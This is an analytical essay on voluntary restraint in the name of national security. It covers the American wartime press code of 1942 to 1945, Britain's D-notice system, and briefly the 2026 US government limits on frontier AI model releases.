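# Voluntary Restraint in the Name of National Security: Its Record in the Press, Science and Frontier AI

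## What voluntary restraint is and how to judge whether it held

Voluntary restraint means holding back a publication, a product or a line of research that one is legally free to pursue. For more than a century governments have asked newspapers, researchers and companies for it in the name of national security, and scientists have sometimes asked it of one another. Some of those asked have been much freer to refuse than others. An American editor in the Second World War could refuse a request from the Office of Censorship, which, as Peter Duffy recounts in Columbia Journalism Review, had no real power to punish journalists. In June 2026 the AI company OpenAI was also legally free to refuse when the US government asked it to limit the release of its model GPT-5.6, but refusing would have been very risky. Two weeks earlier, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout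 of its most powerful model*, the Commerce Department had used export controls that left OpenAI's rival Anthropic no choice but to take two of its top models offline.

### From a request to an order

A bare request carries no threat. The official explains the danger, the editor or scientist decides, and anyone who refuses loses some goodwill at most. A request backed by a threat may be worded the same way, but the government has a law, licence, contract or penalty that it could use against anyone who refuses. An order leaves no choice, so obeying one is not voluntary restraint. Lawyers use the term "prior restraint" for a government order that stops publication in advance, as distinct from punishment afterwards.

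What someone who refused could reasonably have expected to happen next is a better guide to where a case lies on this range than the official wording. The American executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI models (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence) uses the word "voluntary" twice, as the legal journal Just Security points out. It also disclaims any mandatory licensing, which it could not lawfully have imposed without a statute. Yet within the month the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the outcome as an involuntary preapproval regime. Both descriptions can be right, because the threat came from export control law, not from the order.

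Rewards also make it harder to judge how voluntary a decision is. Louise Marie Hurel notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that government contracts and trusted partner status are worth money to AI companies, which gives them a reason to grant access they might otherwise withhold. A company that negotiates alone and under threat of a government penalty has little leverage to refuse. Losing a reward is not strictly a punishment, but it may feel like one to a company that depends on the contract.

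Political scientists call the influence of an unused government power the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert studied environmental self-regulation by industry in Europe and found that companies became willing to regulate themselves when governments threatened to act, but that the threat weakened once a voluntary agreement had prevented legislation. So a threat can get people to join a scheme without making them keep to it. Meyer (2012), in *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy*, offers a counter-example from standard-setting for intermodal freight, which travels by more than one kind of transport. Self-regulation there did not need a credible threat, and a threat could even do damage by making the process political. Neither study concerns secrets or national security, so they are more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about newspapers or AI laboratories.

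### National security framing

Requests of this kind present a matter as a threat to the state. This national security framing changes who decides about the matter and how much they must explain. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known account of how this happens, the theory of securitisation, in *Security* (1998). In their scheme, most issues never concern the state. Some become political and go through ordinary procedures, with public debate and argument over resources. An issue becomes securitised, and leaves those procedures, when someone successfully presents it as a threat to survival that calls for emergency measures.

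According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitisation begins when a securitising actor, usually a person or body in authority such as a minister, declares that something with a claim to survival faces an existential threat. The threatened thing, often the state itself, is the "referent object". The declaration is a speech act, meaning that saying it performs an action, as a wedding vow does. It is only an attempt, or "securitising move", until a relevant audience accepts it, and that acceptance makes the emergency measures legitimate.

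Voluntary restraint fits this scheme fairly well. The request is the securitising move, the editor or company is the audience, and the restraint is the emergency measure. The fit worsens as the threat behind the request grows, because a company may then comply without believing the official case. Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, for example, cited uncertainty about what the model could do as a reason for a phased release, but it also defended the government's customer limits as "the strongest path to broader availability", which is a reason about dealing with Washington.

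Three years before the book, Wæver described in *Securitization and Desecuritization* how calling a development a security problem invites abuse. Whoever does so claims a special right for the state, and the state and its elites decide how far that right extends. Those in power can use the label to take control of an issue for their own purposes, and Wæver saw no easy way to prevent this.

The theory describes how something comes to be treated as a threat, and that threat may still be real. RUSI's commentary accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention but objects to how small a group decides who may use it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, argues that the theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how governments then act. Later scholars, often grouped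 as the Paris School, added that securitisation also works through bureaucratic routine, without any declared emergency. This matters for voluntary restraint, much of which is arranged through standing committees and telephone calls.

Secrecy makes the claim of danger hard for outsiders to check. An official who wants an editor to drop a story about a broken enemy code cannot prove the harm in public without revealing that the code is broken. Everyone else has to trust that the threat is real and that the official is acting in good faith. *Security in the balance*, a study of how the British state kept papers about the 2003 Iraq War secret, describes how theorists of deliberative democracy address this problem. They accept a secret decision if it could withstand public scrutiny and if, where it rests on secret evidence, officials give good reasons for the secrecy and let others check the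 evidence later. The study finds British freedom of information law lopsided by this standard, because the law provides for weighing the harm that disclosure might do but has no equivalent provision for the harm that secrecy might do.

The same two conditions help distinguish AI schemes. Under the American order of June 2026, a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview before release. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models, but as RUSI points out, it does so on a published statutory basis. Outsiders can therefore examine and dispute the European criteria but not the American ones.

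### Five questions for every case

A scheme can do well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to keep five questions apart.

1. How many of the relevant actors joined? The count should include everyone able to publish or build the thing in question, whether or not anybody asked them.
2. Did those who joined comply? Compliance is the degree to which they actually held back, and a signature is not evidence of it.
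3. Did the restraint prevent the feared harm, or at least delay it?
4. How long did the restraint last? A moratorium, which is an agreed pause for a fixed time or until a condition is met, may be a success precisely because it ended on schedule.
5. Was it legitimate? That is, did those bound or affected have good reason to accept it as fair and properly authorised? The critics whom Roytburg and Nolan cite faulted the American handling of AI releases on this ground, since it had no published criteria and no appeal.

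The third question is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restraint. When a secret is kept and no harm follows, the restraint may have prevented harm. But the enemy might already have known the secret, might have missed the story had it run, or might have been unable to use it.

A single outcome proves little about the value of silence, as two disclosures about codebreaking show. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read aloud from deciphered Soviet telegrams, and the Soviet government adopted a new encryption system, according to *Security in the balance*. But when the Chicago Tribune printed a story in June 1942 implying that the US Navy had broken Japan's operational code, Japan did not change it, according to Columbia Journalism Review. An official who asks for silence has to act on the risk beforehand, so a request can be reasonable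 even if it turns out to have achieved nothing.

Some evidence can help show whether restraint made a difference. The other side's archives may open, or someone who refused to hold back may publish what others suppressed, with visible results. An independent group may also make the same discovery later, which gives a rough estimate of the delay. Claims that restraint caused a delay are therefore usually better supported than claims that it prevented a disaster. The officials who asked for restraint often have the best evidence, but they also have a stake in the answer.

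### The holdout problem

A holdout is an actor that stays outside an agreement or leaves it, and whose conduct can defeat the restraint of the rest. If one newspaper prints a secret, the others protect very little by withholding it. The difficulty of maintaining restraint grows quickly with the number of actors involved.

Suppose that each of n actors independently holds back with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them hold back is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for ten actors and about 0.006 for 100. For 100 actors to match the probability for ten, each would have to hold back with probability of about 0.995.

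Reliability in turn depends on how much an actor expects to gain by waiting. Suppose an actor values full restraint at 3 and loses 1 by waiting, where the loss might be a scoop or a few months of sales. Waiting brings the benefit only if the other n − 1 actors all hold back too, so the expected benefit is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 3. This is 0.95⁹ × 3 ≈ 1.89 with ten actors, but only 0.95²⁹ × 3 ≈ 0.68 with 30. The expected benefit exceeds the loss with up to 22 actors, but not with 23 or more.

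| Number of actors | Chance that all hold back | Expected value of waiting, at a cost of 1 | Reliability of each other actor at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.89 | 88.5% |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 96.3% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 98.9% |

In the larger groups, actors who work through this arithmetic will stop waiting, which gives the others even less reason to wait, so the assumed 0.95 was too high. A threatened penalty can restore the incentive to wait, but it makes the restraint less voluntary. If going ahead brings a penalty of 0.5, waiting is the better choice whenever its expected value exceeds 0.5, as it does with 30 actors.

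Voluntary restraint can fail even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when agents who care only about the common good each decide alone whether to take a step that affects everyone, the group takes it more often than is best. This happens because estimates of harm vary, and the agent with the lowest estimate acts first. If a story is dangerous, and each of ten editors has an independent 5 percent chance of judging it harmless, the chance that at least one prints it is about 40 percent. The paper proposes a norm against acting alone. Such a norm has an obvious drawback in journalism, where the lone editor is sometimes the one who has recognized that an official argument is bad.

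The calculation leaves out two important things. The first is that actors watch one another, so their choices are not independent. Visible restraint by rivals makes waiting easier, and one visible defection can lead everyone to abandon restraint. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports an experiment with students in Vienna that gives some idea of how much communication can help. Each member of a group of ten received 20 tokens, and the group avoided a loss of €15 per person only if every member contributed at least 15 tokens. About 30 percent of groups succeeded without communication, compared with nine in ten after members exchanged non-binding pledges. But when the required contribution was uncertain, anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens, the average chance of success was only 15 percent even with pledges. The stakes were small and the pledges only minutes old, so the figures will not carry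 over to newspapers or AI companies. The effect of uncertainty is still relevant, because people whom a government asks to hold back often do not know how much restraint would be enough.

The calculation also treats restraint as all or nothing, but partial restraint can still cause a useful delay. Suppose nine companies hold back a model that is good at breaking into computers, and a tenth, four months behind them, releases its own as soon as it can. The restraint failed by the arithmetic above, but it gave defenders four months to repair their software. In wartime a much shorter delay may be enough, because a convoy's sailing date needs to stay secret only until the ships arrive.

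## The American wartime press code, 1942–1945

Twelve days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order creating the Office of Censorship. He chose Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, to run it. According to *Secrets of Victory* (Hanyok, 2002), a review of the main history of the office, Price accepted only after assurances that he would answer directly to Roosevelt and that press censorship would stay voluntary.

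Most of the office's work was compulsory censorship. Congress had given the president power to censor every letter, cable and telephone call that crossed the border, and anyone who evaded the censors risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), a master's thesis that draws on letters from Price, reports that compulsory censorship made up 99 percent of the office's work. At its peak in February 1943 the office employed 14,462 people, most of them reading mail. The voluntary scheme covered only what American newspapers, magazines and radio stations told the public at home. At the end of 1942 it had a staff of 16 for the press and 16 for radio, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

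### What Price asked for

On 15 January 1942 the Office of Censorship issued one code for the press and another for broadcasters. It asked them to withhold news about troops, ships, aircraft, fortifications, war production and the president's movements, along with most news about the weather. Editors could publish any of this once an "appropriate authority" had released it, meaning whoever was responsible for the matter, from a combat commander to the head of a government department. The rule kept Byron Price, the office's director, out of many quarrels because he did not have to decide when to announce the loss of a ship, but it left that decision to the officials whom the news was most likely to embarrass.

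Broadcasters had further rules, because a spy might use an open microphone or a song request to send a signal. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) asked stations to refuse telephone requests for music and to hold written ones for an unspecified time before playing them. The office also offered advice 24 hours a day and told station managers to appeal to it whenever any other official made a request that seemed unreasonable.

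Price worried about such officials. In a wartime news report reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*, he said he did not want a situation in which "everybody who walks into a newspaper office can suppress a news story". He said that no government agency could give newspapers orders about what to publish, and that "all we can do is request".

In an April 1942 address to newspaper editors, collected in Summers (1942), *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio*, Price explained why the requests mattered. Once a newspaper had printed something, he said, it was very hard to keep it off the radio, where people abroad could hear it, and there was then little point in cutting it out of letters and cables. Some editors complained that he asked them to withhold things thousands of people had seen. Price replied that witnesses to a sinking tell a dozen different stories, that newspapers are expert at finding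 out which one is true, and that he saw no reason to do that work for enemy agents.

*Fortune* magazine had taken the opposite view in June 1941, in an article that Summers also reprints. It argued that a German agent could learn that a British warship had docked by walking down to the waterfront, without needing a newspaper. The magazine wanted the government to protect a small number of real secrets at the source, watch the borders, and otherwise leave the press alone.

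Price's argument is stronger for facts that take skilled reporting to establish, or that are useful only if transmitted quickly, but it is weak for an event such as a snowstorm. McDaniel explains that a submarine's meteorologist could predict weather on the Atlantic coast from radio reports of conditions at three places further west, whereas an agent who read a forecast in a newspaper still had to get it to the submarine.

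### How well journalists complied

*Secrets of Victory* (Sweeney, 2001) found that no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its purpose. That is a strong record for a code that covered more than 2,000 daily newspapers, about 11,000 weeklies and 925 radio stations. Yet *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes many leaks about the atomic bomb project. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, officials investigated more than 1,500 leaks and cases of loose talk after September 1943.

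Both accounts can be right because they count different things. Most of the 1,500 incidents were inadvertent slips. Officials also took disciplinary action over more than 1,200 violations in the handling of classified material, so the project's own workers, whom the press code did not cover, were evidently a large part of the problem. Sweeney leaves out violations by journalists who had not received the code, had not read it or had misunderstood it, though he says there were thousands of these.

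The worst press leak that Wellerstein describes may belong among them. In March 1944 John Raper of the Cleveland Press returned from a holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions. He did not guess that the work there involved atomic energy, and thought the most interesting rumour was about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. The military head of Los Alamos complained that the newspaper had ignored the censorship code, but this does not show that Raper or his editor knew they were breaking it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Price's office then stopped Time magazine from publishing a related story. Wellerstein concludes that voluntary censorship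 usually took effect after the damage was done.

Sweeney's finding also depends on what journalists said about their own intentions, and any editor who broke the code on purpose had good reason to call it an accident. In the spring of 1942 the office told editors that a Russian diplomat was coming and asked them not to mention it. The Philadelphia Daily News printed a sentence about a secret visit by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Its publisher said the breach was unintentional. McDaniel recounts that Price publicly named the newspaper and said he had received no satisfactory explanation.

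Journalists also complied less with rules they thought silly. Many publishers saw no logic in the restrictions on printed weather news, and McDaniel rates their compliance as half-hearted at best. The Office of Censorship complained to the radio networks that quiz show hosts commonly chatted with contestants about the weather, and in January 1945 it warned stations that some had become lax about street interviews. These lapses were minor, and journalists kept the largest secrets much better. The columnist Drew Pearson, who published almost every other scoop he could find, knew about the atomic bomb for months and did not report it.

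### The Chicago Tribune and Midway

On 7 June 1942, as the Battle of Midway was ending, the Chicago Tribune published a story that implied the US Navy had broken Japan's code. It said the Navy had known about the attack in advance, and it described the make-up of three Japanese forces in detail. Its author, Stanley Johnston, had been aboard a Navy ship in the Pacific. Hanyok writes that Johnston had seen a list of the Japanese ships in a message from Admiral Chester Nimitz, which someone had carelessly left lying out.

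The story does not seem to have broken the code. Columbia Journalism Review points out that the guidelines did not mention the movements of enemy ships in enemy waters. According to the FBI's *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago Tribune and Other Papers Concerning Midway Battle* (1942), N. R. Howard, Price's assistant director for the press, had some doubts when he first read the story, but after hearing from the Tribune he judged it such a borderline case that he planned no action.

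War correspondents also normally signed a contract promising to submit their stories to military censors, but Johnston had signed only a form releasing the Navy from liability for injuries. Howard knew of no other correspondent in that position.

The day after the story appeared, Price's office asked broadcasters not to mention naval dispositions that would indicate prior knowledge of enemy movements. Anyone who had read the story could have taken the request as confirmation of it. A copy of the request survives in the files of WGN, the Tribune's radio station.

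The government meanwhile tried to charge the Tribune under the Espionage Act of 1917. *Aint Justice Wonderful* (Sweeney and Washburn, 2014) calls this the government's only wartime attempt to prosecute a member of the mainstream press under that law. A grand jury in Chicago declined to indict, and Time's *Mystery in Chicago* quotes the special prosecutor as saying that the jury had found no violation of law. Columbia Journalism Review attributes the failure to the absence of Navy officials, who feared that testifying would reveal other secrets. The National Security Archive (2017), which has published documents from the case, adds that senior officials themselves had doubts about the case.

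The Espionage Act was therefore a weaker threat than it looked, at least when the secret was too sensitive to explain in court. Hanyok argues that by repeatedly trying to punish the Tribune, the Navy made Japan more likely to notice. By contrast, according to Time's *Navy v. Tribune*, Washington reporters knew about the case for weeks before the grand jury met but did not write about it because officials had asked them not to.

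### The note on atomic research

A request not to publish something has to describe it, and the description can be a clue. On 28 June 1943, in a confidential note about war experiments, Price asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing about "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or any equivalent. The note also covered military uses of radioactive materials, heavy water and cyclotrons (particle accelerators), and listed uranium, thorium, deuterium and six other substances.

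Until then, an editor might not have known that the United States had an atomic programme. Physicists had discussed uranium fission in public before they began to withhold their papers in 1940, so anyone who remembered those discussions could now make a good guess at what the government was building. Some of the listed elements, such as rhenium and ytterbium, had no important part in the bomb, and Price's office may have included them to hide which ones mattered, but the words "atomic fission" still revealed the subject.

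The alternative was to say nothing and hope that no reporter came across the subject. That would have avoided telling thousands of people what the secret was, but an editor who received an innocent article about uranium would have had no reason to stop it. The Office of Censorship used a less revealing method in its code of December 1943, which listed uranium between natural rubber and chromium among the strategic materials whose imports and stockpiles stations should not discuss. This protected much less than the confidential note but drew far less attention.

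Local arrangements also helped. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, asked newspapers not to write about the site and promised to give them the news when the secret came out. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him as saying he kept this promise on the day of the first bombing. The arrangement made it easier for an editor to stay silent, since a rival who also kept quiet would not get the story first.

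The bomb surprised the public in August 1945, but press silence only partly explains why. Wellerstein finds no sign that Germany or Japan made much use of the Cleveland Press story, and he attributes a good deal of the project's secrecy to luck. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb from spies inside the project, such as Klaus Fuchs, which press silence could not have prevented.

### The balloon bombs

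In late 1944 Japan began launching paper balloons, about thirty feet across, to carry small bombs to North America on the wind. It launched roughly 10,000, and fewer than a tenth arrived. People found them in California, Oregon and Montana, and as far east as Michigan. A few local newspapers printed stories before Price's office asked editors to stop. The office wanted to keep Tokyo from learning whether the balloons had worked, which was reasonable because Japan had no easy way to find out where they landed.

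The people most at risk had no say in what the press withheld. On 5 May 1945, children on a Sunday school picnic in Oregon found a Japanese balloon bomb on the ground. It exploded when one of them picked it up, killing five children and a woman. Reporters asked to publish the story, but after consulting the military, the censors told them not to mention bombs, balloons or Japan. Newspapers attributed the deaths to an explosion of undetermined cause.

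Oregon officials pointed out that children would soon be in the woods for the school holidays. The Army then began warning pupils west of the Mississippi about strange objects. According to McDaniel, parents wanted to know what the warnings were about, and editors asked why they could not print what schoolchildren already knew. The censors relented and let the press report on the balloons, provided it left out injuries, the location of explosions and the number of landings.

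Hanyok says that Price asked for at least a partial release of information about the danger and that the Navy refused. McDaniel names the War Department as the authority for releasing such news. Either way, the "appropriate authority" rule gave the decision to the military, not to Price. Hanyok suggests that the silence may have contributed to some of the few casualties. The benefit of the silence is harder to establish, because neither account offers evidence that news reports would have led Japan to send more balloons or aim them better. A warning not to touch unfamiliar objects, without details of where the balloons had landed, would have told Japan little. Officials settled on such a warning after children had died.

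### The threats behind the requests

No law required anyone to obey the code. An editor who broke it might receive a letter from Price, and after a serious breach Price might name the newspaper publicly, as he did with the Philadelphia Daily News. Only the Justice Department could prosecute, and it needed evidence of a crime under the Espionage Act or a similar law. Officials could also penalize a reporter informally, for instance by keeping him out of press conferences.

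Price did not want more power than he had. Early in 1942 Roosevelt's administration backed a bill that would have made it a crime to disclose the contents of any document a department had declared secret or confidential. Price told the attorney general, Francis Biddle, that the bill would amount to compulsory censorship, and it died in committee. Biddle also advised Price that he could lawfully control the country's commercial radio stations. Sweeney describes this as an unsought invitation to almost absolute power, but Price kept the radio code voluntary.

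Price was still willing to warn journalists that compulsory censorship might replace the voluntary code. When the columnist Westbrook Pegler announced that he would publish the president's next domestic travel plans in advance, Price told Pegler's employer, King Features, that widespread defiance would have that result. Pegler did not publish the plans.

Radio stations were more exposed to government pressure than newspapers because they needed a federal licence. Foreign-language broadcasters had the least freedom. The 1943 code stated that Roosevelt had made the Office of Censorship responsible for removing from the air any foreign-language broadcaster it judged a danger to the war effort. In practice, Price worked through station managers. McDaniel mentions one German-language and one Italian-language announcer whose managers removed them at Price's request, which is hard to call voluntary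 from the announcers' point of view.

The government used its control of the mail more harshly. Social Justice, the weekly of the Catholic priest and radio preacher Charles Coughlin, blamed Roosevelt for Pearl Harbor and in March 1942 accused Jews of having started the war. Roosevelt sent copies to Biddle and asked what he was doing to stop it. In April Biddle had the postmaster general use the Espionage Act to try to revoke the newspaper's cheap second-class mailing rate. He also sent an emissary to the archbishop of Detroit, who ordered Coughlin to make no more public statements during the war or lose his priesthood. Coughlin obeyed, and the newspaper closed.

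McDaniel cites a count in the New Republic that nearly forty magazines had lost their mailing privileges by October 1942. Price later told McDaniel that he would not have thought the number was so high. He said the Post Office consulted his staff in some cases but not in others, and that his office never interfered with editorial opinion. That may well be true of his office, but it would have done little to reassure a publisher worried about losing mailing privileges.

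The FBI investigated Black newspapers whose campaigns against segregation it considered harmful to morale, although the Justice Department brought no sedition case against any major one. The censors also restricted news about race. When a gunfight between Black and white soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killed three people in April 1942, the Army kept the story off the radio with the support of Price's office. Newspapers began to report it the following day. Norman Carlson, a former chief postal censor, told McDaniel that reports of racial violence gave the enemy material for propaganda. The code did not restrict news of domestic grievances, but the government could have used Carlson's reasoning to suppress almost any of them.

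It is difficult to say how much these threats contributed to compliance. *Fortune* had warned in 1941 that editors without clear rules might violate the Espionage Act or lose their mailing privileges, so publishers knew about both dangers. But most of the publications that lost their mailing privileges had been punished for their opinions, and the one large newspaper that faced prosecution over a military secret escaped punishment. Compulsory censorship was probably the more effective threat, because it would have applied to every editor, including those who had followed the code.

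### Why the code held, and what the press gave up

The press code did not collapse quickly, although the holdout problem suggests that a scheme with thousands of members should. That reasoning assumes that one defector ruins the scheme and that each member decides independently, and neither was true here. Most editors never had a secret worth printing, and those who did could usually count on their competitors to wait as well.

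Sweeney emphasises this sense of equal treatment. Journalists supported the war and would accept a sacrifice if their rivals made it too. They preferred the code to helping the enemy or submitting to full government control. A newspaper that Price named as a violator risked ridicule, its competitors' anger and perhaps a loss of circulation. Sweeney also credits Price himself, who had worked with hundreds of these journalists and believed that people do more when asked than when ordered. It helped that the scheme had an obvious end. Price cancelled the code on 15 August 1945, within hours of Japan's announcement that it would stop fighting.

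These reasons are convincing, though it is impossible to tell how much editors acted from patriotism and how much from fear of compulsion, since both pushed them the same way. Sweeney also reports that almost all journalists, military leaders and officials thought the system was wisely run, and that the American Civil Liberties Union said the system had raised "almost no issues". McDaniel's survey of the wartime press shows more discontent. Magazines such as Time and the New Republic complained often and sharply, especially about delays in reporting losses.

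Some of those complaints concern secrecy that would have existed without any code. The Navy withheld its own news of the loss of three cruisers for 65 days, while Australia announced the loss of its cruiser in the same battle after ten. But the "appropriate authority" rule made such delays easier to maintain, because editors who learned of a loss independently had agreed to wait for the Navy to announce it. In early 1942, people near Palm Beach, Florida, watched from the shore as a German submarine fought Allied ships, and local newspapers could not mention the sinkings for a week.

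In a January 1942 column that Summers reprints, the Washington correspondent Arthur Krock accepted censorship as an essential evil of war unless officials used it to hide incompetence. But he saw that if officials withheld all the important facts about arms production, even from journalists in confidence, nobody outside could tell whether they were running it competently.

Some press scrutiny continued. Journalists could still criticise the censors, and Price sometimes ruled for publication against the military's wishes. He had adopted a British maxim that what does not concern the war does not concern the censor. When Pearson wanted to report in 1943 that General George Patton had slapped a soldier in a military hospital, Price disliked the story but, according to Columbia Journalism Review, let it run because it revealed no military secret.

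The charge of lost scrutiny is strongest where the code went beyond that maxim, above all in protecting the president. Restrictions on news of Roosevelt's travels had a clear military purpose when he crossed the Atlantic to meet Allied leaders, but much less of one when he campaigned at home. Hanyok summarises Sweeney's evidence that Roosevelt used the limits on photographs and on reports of his whereabouts to hide his infirmity during the 1944 election. Voters' claim to know about his condition outweighed the risk that the news would give Germany and Japan some encouragement. Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than three months into his fourth term.

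## Britain's D-notice system since 1912

Britain's system of voluntary press restraint began in peacetime and still operates, whereas Byron Price's code ended with the war. A standing committee of officials and journalists agrees on the kinds of military and intelligence information that editors should seek advice about before publishing. For most of its history it did this through "D-notices" (D for defence). The committee became the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee in 2015, but people still speak of D-notices.

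### What the press agreed to

According to the DSMA Committee's own history, the Admiralty and the War Office wanted to stop newspapers from printing anything useful to a future enemy. On 13 August 1912 they met representatives of the press associations and agreed to set up a joint body. The press asked for and received an assurance that this body would deal only with matters that really affected the national interest.

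The arrangement at first covered only news that nobody outside Whitehall knew until the government released it. Before the end of the year, officials also asked newspapers to hold back secrets they had learned from other sources. This was a bigger concession, because the government had no claim on information that a newspaper had found for itself. The press set two conditions. Each department had to name someone whom editors could consult, and officials had to promise to ask for silence only about real secrets, leaving editors free to criticise policy. Several later quarrels were about whether the government had kept that promise.

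The scheme was suspended during the Second World War, when official press censorship replaced it, and resumed afterwards. In 1971 the committee replaced its individual notices with standing ones. There are now five, covering military operations, weapons, the intelligence agencies and special forces, sensitive sites, and people in sensitive jobs.

### How the advice works

The notices are too general to settle whether a particular sentence is dangerous, so the committee's secretary, a retired army brigadier named Geoffrey Dodds, and his two deputies handle most of the work. A journalist with a sensitive story can contact one of them at any hour. The secretary consults the government department concerned and suggests what to leave out or how to avoid the problem, for example by blurring a face. This is a form of prepublication review, but the editor may accept all, some or none of the advice.

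According to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*, the committee has 17 media members and four from government departments, with a chairman from the Ministry of Defence. Officials cannot issue a notice without the media members' consent. The notices do not apply to information already widely available, and embarrassment to the government is not a valid reason for advising against publication.

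### The law behind the advice

The DSMA Committee says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it has no sanctions "except those of argument and persuasion". However, a government department can call in the police or ask a court for an injunction, and the Official Secrets Acts make some disclosures a crime. Following the secretary's advice gives an editor no immunity. In 2022 Australian police asked Dodds whether a journalist could defend a prosecution by showing that the committee had seen no risk in a story. He replied that there was "no legal basis for this", according to minutes obtained for *Lifting the Secrecy Around Plans to Censor Journalists* (2026), an article in Declassified Australia, a small outlet hostile to the scheme.

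The threat of prosecution can do harm even without a conviction. The Oxford University Press' *Chapter 32 additional material*, a supplement to a law textbook for journalists, describes how police raided the home of the defence writer Tony Geraghty in 1998, after he published a book on the conflict in Northern Ireland. They charged him under the Official Secrets Act, and the authorities dropped the case a year later.

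The committee openly explains why the government does not always go to court. Legal action is slow and expensive, attracts bad publicity, and may fail. An injunction also tends to stop the whole story, even when the government only needs to remove one detail, such as an agent's name. Most of these reasons concern the government's convenience. They also imply that a department may still sue if persuasion fails and the secret matters enough. The advice is therefore a request backed by the threat of legal action, although the secretary who gives it does not control that threat.

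### The cable-vetting dispute of 1967

On Thursday 16 February 1967 Chapman Pincher of the Daily Express learned that officials were collecting copies of private cables and telegrams for the security authorities to inspect. He telephoned the D-notice committee's secretary, Colonel L. G. Lohan, who said that no D-notice applied to the story as he understood it. The following Monday Lohan, who had since learned more, asked Pincher over lunch to hold the story back. The Express decided that evening to publish, and was already printing in Glasgow when Lohan found out.

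The attorney general told MPs, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *The D Notice System*, that the editor of the Express changed his mind at 12.45 a.m. and ordered the story removed. Five minutes later he heard that The Times and the Daily Mail were publishing it, and he put it back. The Mail had held the story for nearly a week and went ahead only after Lohan told it that the Express was publishing. The Express and the Mail had both been willing to wait, at least for a while, and each published because a rival was doing so.

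That afternoon the prime minister, Harold Wilson, accused the Express of "a clear breach of two D Notices". He then appointed an inquiry under Lord Radcliffe, a senior judge. Radcliffe found that the wording of one notice seemed to cover the story, but that in practice the notice had a narrower meaning, so it would be wrong to call the article a breach. Lohan also thought there had been no clear breach. But Radcliffe confirmed that the vetting was not new, which weakened the newspaper's more sensational claims.

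Wilson rejected the main finding. He told the Commons in June that the system was "in danger of total collapse" (Hansard, 1967). His government said the article had caused potentially grave damage but could not explain how without revealing more secrets, so nobody outside government could check the claim.

The Express had consulted the secretary, who gave it reason to think it was within the rules. The prime minister still accused it in Parliament of breaking them, and he was free to ignore the independent inquiry that cleared it. The affair also damaged the scheme. In October, *The Navy's back* (McLachlan, 1967) reported that newspapers had ignored new D-notices when covering Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who had spied for Moscow. These notices were milder than those they replaced, and the press members of the committee had thought them reasonable.

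### The BBC injunction of 1987

In December 1987 the government went to court over *My Country Right or Wrong*, a three-part BBC Radio 4 series on the security services that the D-notice committee's secretary had cleared. The series included interviews with nine current or former members of the services. According to Hansard (1987), the government learned the extent of these interviews from a newspaper gossip column on 3 December, the day before the first episode was due. It asked for a transcript, and the BBC refused. That afternoon a judge granted an injunction, a form of prior restraint that American courts very rarely allow against a publisher. The injunction barred any interview with such people about their work and any information derived from them, including the fact that they had worked for the services.

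In letters reproduced in Hansard's *D Notice Committee* (1988), the committee's chairman argued that the case fell outside the D-notice system because it concerned intelligence officers' lifelong duty of confidentiality to the Crown. J. M. Ramsden, who led the press side of the committee, replied that the secretary had found nothing in the programme that would harm national security. The attorney general, Sir Patrick Mayhew, told MPs that there was nothing wrong with the D-notice procedure and that he had not corresponded with the committee's secretary.

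The argument from confidentiality meant that the secretary's clearance gave very little protection to any story that relied on former officers. He judges whether particular facts would do harm, but the duty of confidentiality covers harmless facts too. The government was also trying to suppress *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former MI5 officer Peter Wright, at the time, and Mayhew worried that allowing the BBC series would make the government look inconsistent.

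The BBC's refusal to show its transcript gave the government some excuse for suing. But officials agreed that the first episode could be broadcast once the BBC produced its text in court, which suggests that the secretary had been right about that episode at least. According to Hansard (1988), the rest of the series was still under injunction in March 1988. Ramsden warned that the press would stop trusting a government that sued over material the committee had no objection to.

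### Snowden and the review of 2015

In June 2013 the Guardian began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Many concerned the agency's British partner, GCHQ. The D-notice committee (then the DPBAC) recorded in its *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2013) that the Guardian had not consulted the committee's secretary before publishing. Because its trade association belonged to the scheme, the newspaper was obliged to seek advice, though not to follow it.

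The editor feared that sharing the story might lead to an injunction. The press side of the committee thought he had misunderstood the promise of confidentiality, but his fear had some basis. The secretary normally consults the department concerned, which may then guess that a story is coming. The BBC case had also shown that the secretary's approval would not stop the government from going to court. There is no evidence in either case that a secretary passed a journalist's plans to government lawyers.

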